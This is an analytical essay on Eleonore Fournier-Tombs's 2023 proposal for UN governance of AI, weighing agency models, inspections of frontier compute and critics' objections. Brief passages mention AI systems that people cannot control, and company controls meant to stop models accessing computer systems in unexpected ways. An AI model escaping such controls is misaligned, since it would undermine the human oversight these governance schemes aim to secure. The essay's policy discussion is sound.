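# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs on how the United Nations could govern AI

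## Fournier-Tombs, the UN process and the case for a UN lead

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs is a data scientist who has worked in several parts of the United Nations and has written about how the UN could govern artificial intelligence. AI governance means the laws, technical standards and institutions through which governments try to steer how companies and public bodies build and use AI. Most of it is still national or regional, but the UN has been trying to add global governance since 2023. In October 2023 the Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the AI Advisory Body), which published its final report in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence about AI. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others that first met in Geneva in July 2026.

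Fournier-Tombs came to AI governance from data work. For her doctorate at the University of Geneva, she built a machine-learning method that measures the quality of online political debate, according to *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, her profile at the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR). She managed data for the UN's Human Development Report Office from 2012 to 2015. From 2018 to 2020 she worked at the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, where she helped model COVID-19 in countries already in humanitarian crisis. After working at the World Bank and the University of Ottawa, she became head of the Anticipatory Action and Innovation programme at UNU-CPR, which started the programme in 2023.

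She then became research lead for the AI Advisory Body. UNU-CPR's announcement said she would coordinate research support for the body's 38 experts. She was not one of those experts, so the body's conclusions can't be attributed to her. She has since left the UN. StateScoop, a news site about technology in US state government, reported on 12 January 2026 that New York State had named her its chief AI officer.

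Her main paper on global AI governance came out of UNU-CPR, a think tank inside the UN that has academic independence under a charter the General Assembly adopted in 1973. Its parent, the United Nations University, takes no money from the UN's regular budget and is funded mostly by endowment income and voluntary contributions, according to UN Today. The centre can therefore publish what it likes, but no government has to act on it. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect the official position of even the university. UNU-CPR does, however, have access to the people who draft UN texts.

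### Where the 2023 note came from

Fournier-Tombs wrote *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with Muznah Siddiqui, a colleague at UNU-CPR, and the law professors Céline Castets-Renard and Valère Ndior. They aimed to gather the main open questions about global AI governance in time for the AI Advisory Body's first meetings. The note is dated September 2023, and UNU-CPR published it on 17 October.

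The note builds on one recommendation in *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), by the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism. The Secretary-General had asked this separate board (the Multilateralism Board) for ways to repair international cooperation generally. Its members wanted governments to agree a timeline for a "global architecture" for AI, meaning common definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global AI risks. They complained that existing national and regional efforts were fragmented, left out poorer countries and lagged far behind the private sector. They also disliked "heavy, bureaucratic bodies", which affects what the note could plausibly propose.

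According to UNU-CPR's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), the centre served as the board's secretariat and drafted its report. The note by Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors therefore developed a text that her own institution had drafted. This does not count against the recommendation, but it means the board and the note are not independent sources of support for it.

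Between the two, a workshop at UNU-CPR in July 2023 brought together more than 30 academics and UN "thought leaders". Those who attended and commented on the note included Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and staff of the UN human rights office and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. UNU-CPR's web page for the event, *Global Architecture of AI*, lists two working papers. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), by Hausenloy and Dennis, concerns the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture* (2023) is by Ndior alone. The note's passages on regional organisations and human rights follow Ndior's paper closely, so the reasoning on those points probably originated with him rather than with Fournier-Tombs.

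The note has three parts. The first, on which the others depend, argues that the UN should lead global AI governance. The second lists the components of existing international bodies, such as the UN's civil aviation agency, that a system for governing AI could borrow. The third presents four choices for policymakers: how to keep rules up to date, how to involve companies and civil society, how to fit global rules to regional ones, and which AI the rules should cover.

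### Four premises for a UN lead

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues start from harms that cross borders, such as discriminatory bias, surveillance, deepfakes and autonomous weapons, and conclude that member states "cannot regulate independently".

Taken literally, this is too strong. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in 2021, and the note draws on that draft when it discusses scope. Two weeks after the note appeared, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. A post on the United Nations University's site, *US Executive Order on AI*, called it an important milestone, especially because US companies predominate in the field. A government can do a good deal alone if the leading developers are based in its country. But most governments have no such developers, and their citizens use products governed by rules, if any, that others wrote and can withdraw. So the premise holds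 for most states, and it gives them a reason to want some influence over a handful of other states.

The note then turns to the UN's own work, which it groups under development, human rights and peace. On development, it cites an estimate that AI could help with 134 of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's goals for 2030, and could hold back more than fifty. It mentions poorly paid workers in the Global South who label data for leading AI companies. It also describes Connected Women, a Philippine social enterprise that has given 1,046 scholarships for AI training since 2020, and reports that a fifth of its graduates found work straight away. On human rights, the note argues that existing treaties already apply to AI even though no universal treaty deals with digital activity.

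The evidence on peace is weaker. The most striking case is a lethal 2022 attack on UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which some observers blamed partly on online disinformation. The note offers no evidence that AI produced that disinformation. The broader concern that generative AI will make such campaigns cheaper and more convincing is reasonable without the example.

If all of this is right, the UN has a large stake in how AI goes. That is a reason for it to take part in governing AI, but not enough to show that it should lead. Banking crises also set back development, yet central bankers and supervisors negotiate international bank standards in the Basel Committee, outside the UN.

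The third premise is that without the UN to coordinate them, separate national and regional efforts risk "redundancies and gaps". The authors give no example at that point, but Ndior explains why AI governance is fragmented. Institutions do not agree on what AI is. Many regulate it only indirectly, through things that use it, such as driverless vehicles or facial recognition. Some want a framework for safety or trust, while others want guarantees for users or a compliance regime. Each instrument also tends to have its own narrow goal.

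A year later, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counted the AI standards from the ITU, the engineering association IEEE, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC working jointly. The total rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. The standards had no agreed definition of words such as "fairness" and "safety". This is decent evidence of a coordination problem.

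The fourth premise concerns membership. AI governance also touches data, hardware and the internet, and the note argues that it therefore needs UN leadership and the cooperation of all 193 member states. No other forum for AI has that reach. UN News (2026) described the Global Dialogue as bringing together all 193 states with companies, civil society and academics.

Giving every country a seat can also give every country a veto. The Multilateralism Board made this complaint about the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block progress. It made a similar complaint about talks on autonomous weapons, which had deadlocked in another forum. A seat also doesn't guarantee influence. In September 2026 UNU-CPR published a post with a headline warning that the UN's coming review of its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, "could sideline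 the Global South".

### The 118 countries and Kerry's objection

The best-known evidence for the last two premises is a count by the AI Advisory Body. Its members took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and asked which governments had endorsed each. The sample was:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
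- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's AI safety summit (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit that followed it (2024)

Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 states in the Western group had joined at least one.

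The "seven" in this result is almost uninformative, because one item in the sample is a G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries could have been party to everything. The 118 is more informative, but it also depends on what was counted. The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, all UN instruments with very wide support. It also leaves out any involvement that a country has only through the European Union or the African Union. These choices are fair if the question is who takes part in initiatives outside the UN, but a country that is "party to none" may still have taken part in other discussions of AI governance.

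Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticized the count before the report was published, based on a leaked draft. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* (2024), Kerry argued that it was natural for the G7 countries to go first, since AI had advanced most there and they had the means to act. He thought small groups of like-minded states get further and faster than 193 governments with very different interests. He also named nineteen countries from the Global South, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Laos, that take part in at least one of the existing networks.

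That last point gives his argument only limited support. Brazil and India belong to the G20, so not all nineteen countries are among the 118, and even if they were, 99 would remain. His list is not exhaustive, but it would have to be several times longer to change that conclusion.

Kerry's better argument is that the draft inferred a "governance deficit" from a patchwork of institutions without specifying which jobs, in managing AI's risks or aligning national policies, nobody was already doing. A count of signatories shows only which countries are missing, and the existing networks could fix that by inviting more of them. He wanted the UN to concentrate on spreading access to AI and the skills to use it, where he thought its broad membership was a decisive advantage, and to leave policy to the networks. He feared that a UN "superstructure" above them would slow things down and sharpen geopolitical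 divides.

Later events have weakened part of Kerry's argument. He gave four examples of the networks' work having concrete effects, and two had lapsed by the end of January 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden order that federal agencies had been carrying out, and Canada's AI bill died with the parliamentary session. Voluntary networks depend on their members' continued willingness to take part. However, the UN has not built the superstructure he feared. In its final report, the AI Advisory Body asked for a "light, agile" office and said that its proposed policy dialogue did not mean global governance of every aspect of AI. It did keep one proposal he had objected to, an exchange that would evaluate other bodies' standards. The Global Dialogue that governments eventually created is meant for sharing practices and building common approaches, which is closer to his idea of a facilitator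 than to a rule-maker.

Kerry's distinction between global cooperation and global governance exposes a weakness in the argument Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors make, although they wrote a year before this exchange and he was not answering them. "Lead" can mean convening everyone, writing the rules, or checking that states obey them. If coordination has to include the countries that other forums leave out, then the UN is the obvious convener. The note's premises support that role, but they do not show that the UN should write technical standards or inspect anyone. That would require evidence that the UN does those jobs well. On coordination at least, the AI Advisory Body acknowledged that many UN entities touch on AI governance, but none covers it comprehensively and they coordinate poorly with one another.

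### Rules for the UN's own AI

The UN has to lead in regulating its own use of AI, because international law governs the UN, and national and regional laws do not cover that use. Fournier-Tombs argued in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2021 that the UN therefore needs an internal AI regulation.

She made the same case to general readers that June in an article for The Conversation, which The Next Web republished as *Why the United Nations urgently needs its own regulation for AI*. The European Commission had just proposed that developers of high-risk systems obtain authorisation before deploying them, and she pointed out that UN agencies were already running such systems. The UN refugee agency held a biometric database covering 7.1 million refugees. The World Food Programme used biometric identification in distributing aid, and in 2019 it signed a $45 million contract with the data company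 Palantir. Some UN offices had written ethical guidelines and review procedures, but she considered these "merely best practices with no means of enforcement" because they lacked legal backing.

Her argument was partly about getting useful tools adopted. The refugee agency had built a system, Jetson, to predict the arrival of displaced people at camps in Somalia. It did not seem to have been updated since 2019, and she doubted that it would enter regular operations without some form of certification. Each team of data scientists had to win trust for its own model, whereas a proper authorisation process would make the institution responsible for that.

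The 2023 note is milder on this subject. By then an inter-agency working group had published principles for the ethical use of AI in the UN system, and Fournier-Tombs and colleagues ask for further work to detail and implement them. They add that the UN would be in a stronger position to develop international AI law if it first held itself to operational standards. They do not ask for the binding internal regulation that she had called urgent two years earlier.

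## Whether AI needs a new agency, and what it could borrow from existing ones

Even if governments accept that the UN should lead on AI, they still have to decide what sort of body would do the work. Most proposals in 2023 were modelled on an existing organisation. OpenAI head Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons. Others preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

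Fournier-Tombs and colleagues broke all three organisations down into thirteen components and asked what each would look like if it dealt with AI, rather than choosing one organisation. They add that they "do not imply that creating a new body is the only way forward". A government that would never accept an "IAEA for AI" might still accept a regular scientific assessment or a training programme, and existing UN offices could do some of the work.

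| Part | What it would do for AI |
|---|---|
| Secretariat | Serves the system; two UN bodies might set it up jointly, as they did for the IPCC |
| Convention | Sets general duties in a binding treaty and leaves the details to protocols or national law |
| Global standards and protocols | Add narrower rules on subjects such as hardware, trade, labour and open-source technology |
| Assessments | Review the science, and progress both globally and in each country, more often than the IPCC does |
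| Capacity development | Helps states acquire hardware, software, connectivity and skills |
| Invited organizations | Companies, civil society groups and international bodies contribute to meetings but cannot vote |
| Research scientists | AI researchers and social scientists write the assessments |
| Technical commission | Meets regularly, possibly in groups for different topics |
| Governing council | Approves the technical commission's recommendations; ICAO's council has 36 members and the IAEA's has 35 |
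| Assembly | Brings all member states together every one to three years to vote and to elect the council |
| Regional commissions | Lead the work of putting the rules into practice in regions and countries |
| Sectoral coordination | Keeps the policies of other UN agencies compatible with the convention |
| Human rights coordination | Advises, monitors and possibly receives complaints |

Most of these parts describe who would meet or talk to whom, and only a few describe work that the system would do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which the note cites, starts with the work instead. It identifies eight functions, including safety research, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and then groups them into four possible institutions. Starting with the functions makes it easier to notice a job that nobody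 would be doing.

### From convention to protocol

The main legal instrument in the note's design is a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets general duties and leaves specific rules to later agreements, called protocols, or to national law. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues would base it on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which would save time because all 193 UNESCO member states adopted that text in 2021.

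However, they agreed to it as a recommendation. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance*, an article in *International Affairs*, that fewer than a quarter of the signatories had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice by early 2023. Those that did nothing faced no consequences. Some governments may have signed because they risked so little by doing so, in which case the unanimous vote is poor evidence that they would accept the same principles if they were legally binding.

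An invented example shows how a protocol might come about. Suppose some members want every operator of a very large AI data centre to report the centre's size and main users to the national government. The scientists might raise the issue in their latest assessment. A hardware group within the technical commission would then draft a rule. Chipmakers, cloud companies and civil society groups on the approved list could argue over the draft in meetings, but only governments would vote. The human rights mechanism might object that the reports would expose customers' private data, and the commission would revise the draft and send it to the council.

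If the council approved, the protocol might still need a vote in the assembly. The authors would let the council take some decisions alone but do not specify which. This matters because if the assembly met only every three years, a protocol that just missed one session would wait that long for the next. The council would have 35 seats, leaving about four-fifths of the UN's members outside it at any one time. The assembly would fill the seats by rotation and geographic spread, and the authors do not mention reserving any for the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

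Once the protocol was in force, regional commissions would help governments apply it. But if an operator reported only half of its chips and its government ignored the omission, nobody under the note's design would be responsible for visiting the data centre to count them.

### The missing inspectors

People sometimes use "an IAEA for AI" to mean any global AI body. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) defines the phrase more strictly. The IAEA develops safeguards standards, monitors and inspects nuclear activity, and promotes research and access to the technology. An AI agency on the same model would write safety rules, send its own inspectors to check that members followed them, and help members use AI.

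The note's list of thirteen parts includes rules and assistance but no inspection service. The closest equivalents are the unspecified "monitoring mechanisms" in its definition of a convention, the national evaluations in the scientific assessments, and the human rights body's possible complaints procedure. All of these would probably rely on what governments, researchers or complainants chose to disclose.

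ICAO is less intrusive than the IAEA, but it also checks compliance. The AI Advisory Body describes safety audits led by ICAO, combined with audits by member states and restrictions on market access for those that fall short. Hausenloy and Dennis explain that countries can refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification. This is a large part of why airlines and governments take the standards seriously. Belfield says an AI body like ICAO would certify whole jurisdictions, while one like the IAEA would monitor particular companies and data centres.

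Two of the three organisations that Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors examined have some means of checking compliance. Their list includes neither method, although compliance checking is the feature that draws many people to the nuclear model. They do not explain why they left it out. They almost certainly knew of the option, since the paper by Ho and colleagues treats compliance monitoring as a separate function. The Multilateralism Board's dislike of heavy bureaucracies may have discouraged them.

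### Could anyone inspect AI?

IAEA inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful to military uses. Hausenloy and Dennis doubt that anyone could do the equivalent for AI. Inspectors need a clear standard to check against, and governments had not agreed on one. They could examine hardware, but countries would have to let them into data centres. They could test models, but only after developers had built them, and a test can miss dangerous abilities. In 2023 only a few dozen leading experts were doing such tests. Companies rather than states build the models, and once a model is out, people can easily copy it across borders.

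Members of the AI Advisory Body noted that the bargain behind the IAEA concerned weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and they expected military AI to be neither.

David Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the comparison. They reply that computation is physical, since it needs chips, energy and buildings, and that these need protection much as nuclear plants do. The IAEA also audits private installations and deals with medicine and agriculture as well as power and weapons, so neither private ownership nor a wide range of uses rules out an agency. But they care less about the technical match than about how the IAEA works as an institution. Its secretariat is independent enough to contradict powerful members, as its director general did in 2003 when he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

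Belfield makes the more detailed case, which he limits to frontier models, the largest and most capable systems at any given time. He argues that international rules for these models could focus on five to ten companies. By his count, each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An auditor could do some checks remotely, for example by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about what the chip was computing.

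Roberts and colleagues, however, argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. Much of this disagreement is about scope. They are discussing AI policy as a whole, which includes things like facial recognition, and no inspector could track all of that. Belfield seems right that there is something to inspect when the largest models are trained.

It is less clear how much the inspection would achieve. By counting chips, inspectors can tell that someone is training a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous, so they would still need the tests that Hausenloy and Dennis consider inadequate. Falling costs are a further problem. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years, which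 many more organisations could afford. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if frontier AI no longer needed huge data centres, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread over many sites. Inspectors might therefore be able to monitor the newest models without being able to stop older capabilities from spreading.

### The case against an agency

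In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil objects to a general AI agency mainly because AI raises such different problems in different fields. Autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition is a human rights problem, and the shortage of AI skills in poorer countries is a development problem. He proposes that the UN start AI projects within its existing agencies, favour voluntary frameworks, and act as an information hub for countries with little expertise.

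Nabil also doubts that states would agree on an agency's purpose. The first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, in autumn 2023, was not binding, yet five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China. These thirteen countries are a small minority of the UN's members, but the vote still supports his point, because a rule on autonomous weapons achieves little if major military powers reject it.

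Hausenloy and Dennis think the UN is better at establishing norms than at technical regulation. They cite a finding that only 2 per cent of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology. They warn that if the UN tried to regulate before it had the expertise, the countries and companies that matter most might dismiss it. Their programme for the meantime is still quite ambitious for a body without powers of enforcement. They want the UN to hold consultations on what level of risk is acceptable, open companies' safety plans to international scrutiny, and call for a halt to dangerous research.

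The AI Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to consider the functions, form and timeline of a possible agency. Its members decided against recommending one for now. They thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and they saw little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation.

They did list what an agency might do if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. They also suggested thresholds for starting the process: the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain; the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state; and signs of "superintelligence".

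These thresholds are too vague to be much use. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), several US industry leaders had by September 2026 called for a coordinated slowdown and raised the possibility of losing control of AI. On a literal reading, that already amounts to a "prospect" of uncontrollable systems. But the AI Advisory Body did not name anyone to judge when the world had crossed a threshold, and it left any decision to member states. Its members warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge.

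A more practical model in the same report is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty behind it, but its members review one another, and a country that ignores its recommendations damages its own reputation. Similar peer review would add some checking to the note's design without an international inspectorate, but it would depend on governments being willing to criticise each other.

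Two months after the report came out, Carme Artigas, the body's co-chair, argued more bluntly that plenty of treaties and organisations already apply to AI (Emma Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want…*). She said the Geneva Convention covers AI in defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization covers intellectual property, and that a new body would require a huge reorganisation.

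This, like Nabil's argument, works well for uses of AI that fall within an existing field. It works less well for a general-purpose model that no one has yet put to a particular use. If such a model could help people write malware and design pathogens, and could also displace workers, several agencies would have an interest in it, but it's not obvious that any would have the authority or the staff to test it before release.

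### The 2026 call for an agency

Two people involved in the AI Advisory Body have since called for an agency anyway. Simon Chesterman and Hall (2026) published their proposal, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, in the week the Global Dialogue opened. They argue that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate, that national rules are diverging, and that most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI.

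Their International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, help governments build regulatory capacity, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and they do not ask for inspectors with a right of entry. Most of the agency's proposed work already appears in the note's list under assessments, standards and capacity development. The two proposals are therefore fairly close in substance, although they call for an agency and the note avoids committing to one.

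The two proposals differ more on membership. The note's assembly would include every member state. Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of committed governments, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". They expect middle powers such as France, India, Japan and Singapore to build momentum, and they don't want the United States or China to hold up the process.

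Starting the agency as a coalition would be faster, but it weakens one of their own arguments. They praise the UN's Dialogue because every country has a seat, and the agency would lack that advantage until the remaining countries joined.

### Barriers to a binding treaty

Rivalry between states would be a harder problem for a treaty with inspections than institutional design. Roberts and colleagues argue that states see AI as a source of economic and military advantage and do not trust one another to keep agreements about it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's AI development. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said these controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Roberts and colleagues add that international institutions are already struggling with more members, more complicated problems and overlapping mandates.

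The nuclear precedent is not very encouraging. Roberts and colleagues note that governments created the IAEA in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, helped by a shared belief that nuclear weapons threatened human survival. They see no such consensus on AI and would rather strengthen the existing network of institutions, with the OECD as a temporary source of expert guidance.

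The US government has since made its opposition explicit. According to Xinhua, President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Earlier that day, the Secretary-General had called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

Trump repeated the point on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The first wording is about international rules in particular, while the second would also cover strict rules at home. Either would rule out a treaty with inspectors. President Xi, by contrast, called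 for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

American opposition especially damages the inspection model because access to chips would be the strongest incentive to accept inspectors. Belfield proposes building on existing export controls so that only countries with certified AI rules could import the most advanced chips. Washington would then have to offer chips as a reward for good safety rules, but it has mostly used its control over them against China. Business Standard reported that days before Trump's November remarks, the United States had moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

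Other governments could still negotiate a framework convention without the United States and hope that it joined later. They could agree on definitions, assessments and help for poorer members. But unless the United States joined, a hardware protocol like the one in the example would not bind it, and most of the leading AI companies are based there.

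## Four design problems: speed, companies, coordination and scope

Governments that agreed on a UN system for AI, with or without the United States, would still have to decide how it should work. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues devote the last part of the 2023 note to four of these decisions. They take a fairly clear position on speed and voting rights but leave coordination and scope more open.

### Keeping the rules up to date

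AI changes faster than treaties do. Governments can spend years negotiating a treaty, and each must then ratify it. Amending it usually means repeating much of the process. One response is to keep international rules broad and voluntary, so that little in them can go out of date.

Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors think people who equate "agile" policy with vague, non-binding policy have misunderstood the word. It comes from software development, where an agile team releases code in short cycles and corrects it as it goes. The policy equivalent would be a stable framework convention with detailed standards under it. Working groups on particular topics would meet regularly and revise the standards as the technology changed. The convention would have to allow for technology that might replace what people now call AI.

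The analogy with software updates is weakest on consent, because users can often decline an update and developers can withdraw a bad one. A government bound by a new standard may have to pass a law and train officials to apply it, and the working group may then revise the standard again.

Aviation suggests that states are more willing to accept frequent changes to standards when they can opt out. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, the organisation's council can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote, without a new round of ratification. A state that does not intend to comply can notify ICAO of the difference. The 2023 note does not mention an opt-out for AI. Including one would make standards easier to adopt, and would do little harm to a standard for the format of incident reports. It would do much more harm to a limit on large training runs, since a single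 country that opted out could host them. But without an opt-out, governments would be agreeing to follow binding rules before they were written, and many would probably refuse.

The authors also suggest "possibly moving beyond consensus-based models". They don't explain this, but they probably mean majority voting, since their proposed council and assembly would both vote. Consensus is certainly slow. The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can issue binding rules. It took another eleven months to settle how they would work, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Majority voting would have been faster, but a powerful state that loses a vote can still refuse to comply.

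Financial regulation offers another way to make rules that can change quickly and still be enforced. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that AI standards should work like those of the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee. Experts in both bodies can revise a standard without asking parliaments to ratify it. National regulators enforce the Basel rules on bank capital, and countries that ignore the task force risk blacklisting in the financial markets. This looks more realistic than a treaty whose binding rules change every year, but it depends on the largest economies wanting to enforce the standards.

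Short cycles also put ministries with few AI specialists at a disadvantage to large AI companies, which can send someone to every meeting. A ministry with two specialists cannot follow half a dozen working groups. The paper does not discuss this problem.

### Companies and civil society without a vote

The authors want companies to take part because they lead the development of AI and are already proposing policies for it. Besides the approved list of invited organisations, they suggest that the UN hold separate consultations with companies and civil society, and coordinate with ISO, IEEE and bodies such as the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and non-profits together. They reserve the vote for governments because governments, unlike companies, are accountable to their citizens.

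This overstates how democratic the UN's membership is, since many member governments do not face free elections. It is also hard to reconcile with the call for civil society groups to take part in decisions that affect the people they represent, because those groups would have no vote either. A simpler reason for the rule is that a company voting on how strictly it is regulated would have a conflict of interest.

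Companies without a vote still have influence if they hold most of the expertise, as a recent American agreement shows. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding".

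The companies and the administration agreed on a timetable on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for its controls, which are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

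No company needed a vote to get these terms. The companies will write their own standards, hire their own auditors and have their own boards review the results. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that they remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The case supports the note's argument that governments and companies should have separate roles. But it also shows that a formal separation achieves little if officials cannot tell a strict standard from a lax one. If a UN working group proposed a control on AI agents and the companies replied that it was technically impossible, someone would have to be able to contradict them. The note's independent scientists are the obvious candidates, but the note gives them no right to examine companies' models.

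The accord has one clear advantage over the UN in speed, since its first deadlines fell about three months after the signing. But it involves only one government. The other 192 UN members had no part in it, although their citizens use the same products.

Some company leaders have asked for a larger role than invited contributor. In June 2026, they sat with heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body there that would work closely with other democracies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the heads of government not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine". The Brookings commentary recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable.

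That seems right for technical standards, such as how to record what an AI agent has done. Engineers from industry already help write these standards. The case for leaving the vote to governments is stronger when the decision is about how much risk the public should bear.

For consultations, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues propose rotating the participants, perhaps as often as every quarter, and setting diversity quotas. These might cover, for example, location, age, race, gender, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, socioeconomic status and disability. They worry that the people AI harms most are often the least likely to be consulted. But quotas on all eight characteristics would be very hard to fill in a meeting of thirty people, and asking participants to declare their sexual orientation could endanger those from countries that criminalise homosexuality. Frequent rotation would also remove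 people just as they were learning the subject, while companies could keep sending the same experts. The UN's Scientific Panel uses a simpler approach, with forty seats balanced by gender and geography, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*.

Ndior suggests a "notice-and-comment" process instead. The UN would announce that it was drafting rules and invite anyone to respond. It would also separately consult the communities AI affects most. This avoids having to decide who gets a seat, though organisations with lawyers would still find it easier to respond than people without them.

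### Dividing the work

A company that sells the same AI system in Nairobi, Brussels and Jakarta may face three different sets of rules. The authors want these rules to be interoperable, meaning they can differ without making compliance needlessly complicated. They suggest that the UN's regional commissions, such as the Economic Commission for Africa, could carry global standards to countries and bring regional ideas back.

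These commissions are part of the UN and have no authority over the European Union or the African Union, which answer to their own members. Ndior's separate paper deals with this problem more directly. He thinks regions can legitimately write rules that reflect their own history, values and interests, and he notes that the African Union Commission is promoting a common African position on AI. But he worries that each region will develop its rules in isolation even though AI companies operate across several. He therefore wants the UN to review regional work before it builds anything, and to appoint national or regional contact points. He also wants it to consult national regulators, because they know the local companies. He warns that if the UN left out states from the Global South, they might fall back on regional rules or create rival forums.

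Fournier-Tombs also sees human rights law as a way to bring the regions closer together. The European, African and Inter-American human rights conventions protect somewhat different rights, but the preamble of each refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If UN bodies clarified how those rights apply to AI, regional courts might follow their reasoning. This could work in Europe and much of Africa and Latin America. But Asia has no regional human rights court, and the United States never ratified the Inter-American convention, so the courts would have no direct authority over the United States or China, the two countries that lead AI development.

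Ndior expected some states to object to any mention of human rights, but thought the UN should link AI governance to human rights anyway. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that at the first Global Dialogue, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Neither the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, nor Japan's statement mentioned human rights. These omissions don't necessarily indicate opposition, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. Still, the analysis found more common ground on access to AI technology than on rights.

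Ndior also tries to avoid driving states away in his approach to monitoring. He thinks an enforcement mechanism would be the surest way to regulate AI but also the most likely to deter states from taking part. He considers regular reporting by states and companies more acceptable, possibly with independent experts to check the facts when someone complains. That would do more than the note's design to expose a government that ignored a standard, although someone outside the government would have to notice the breach to complain about it.

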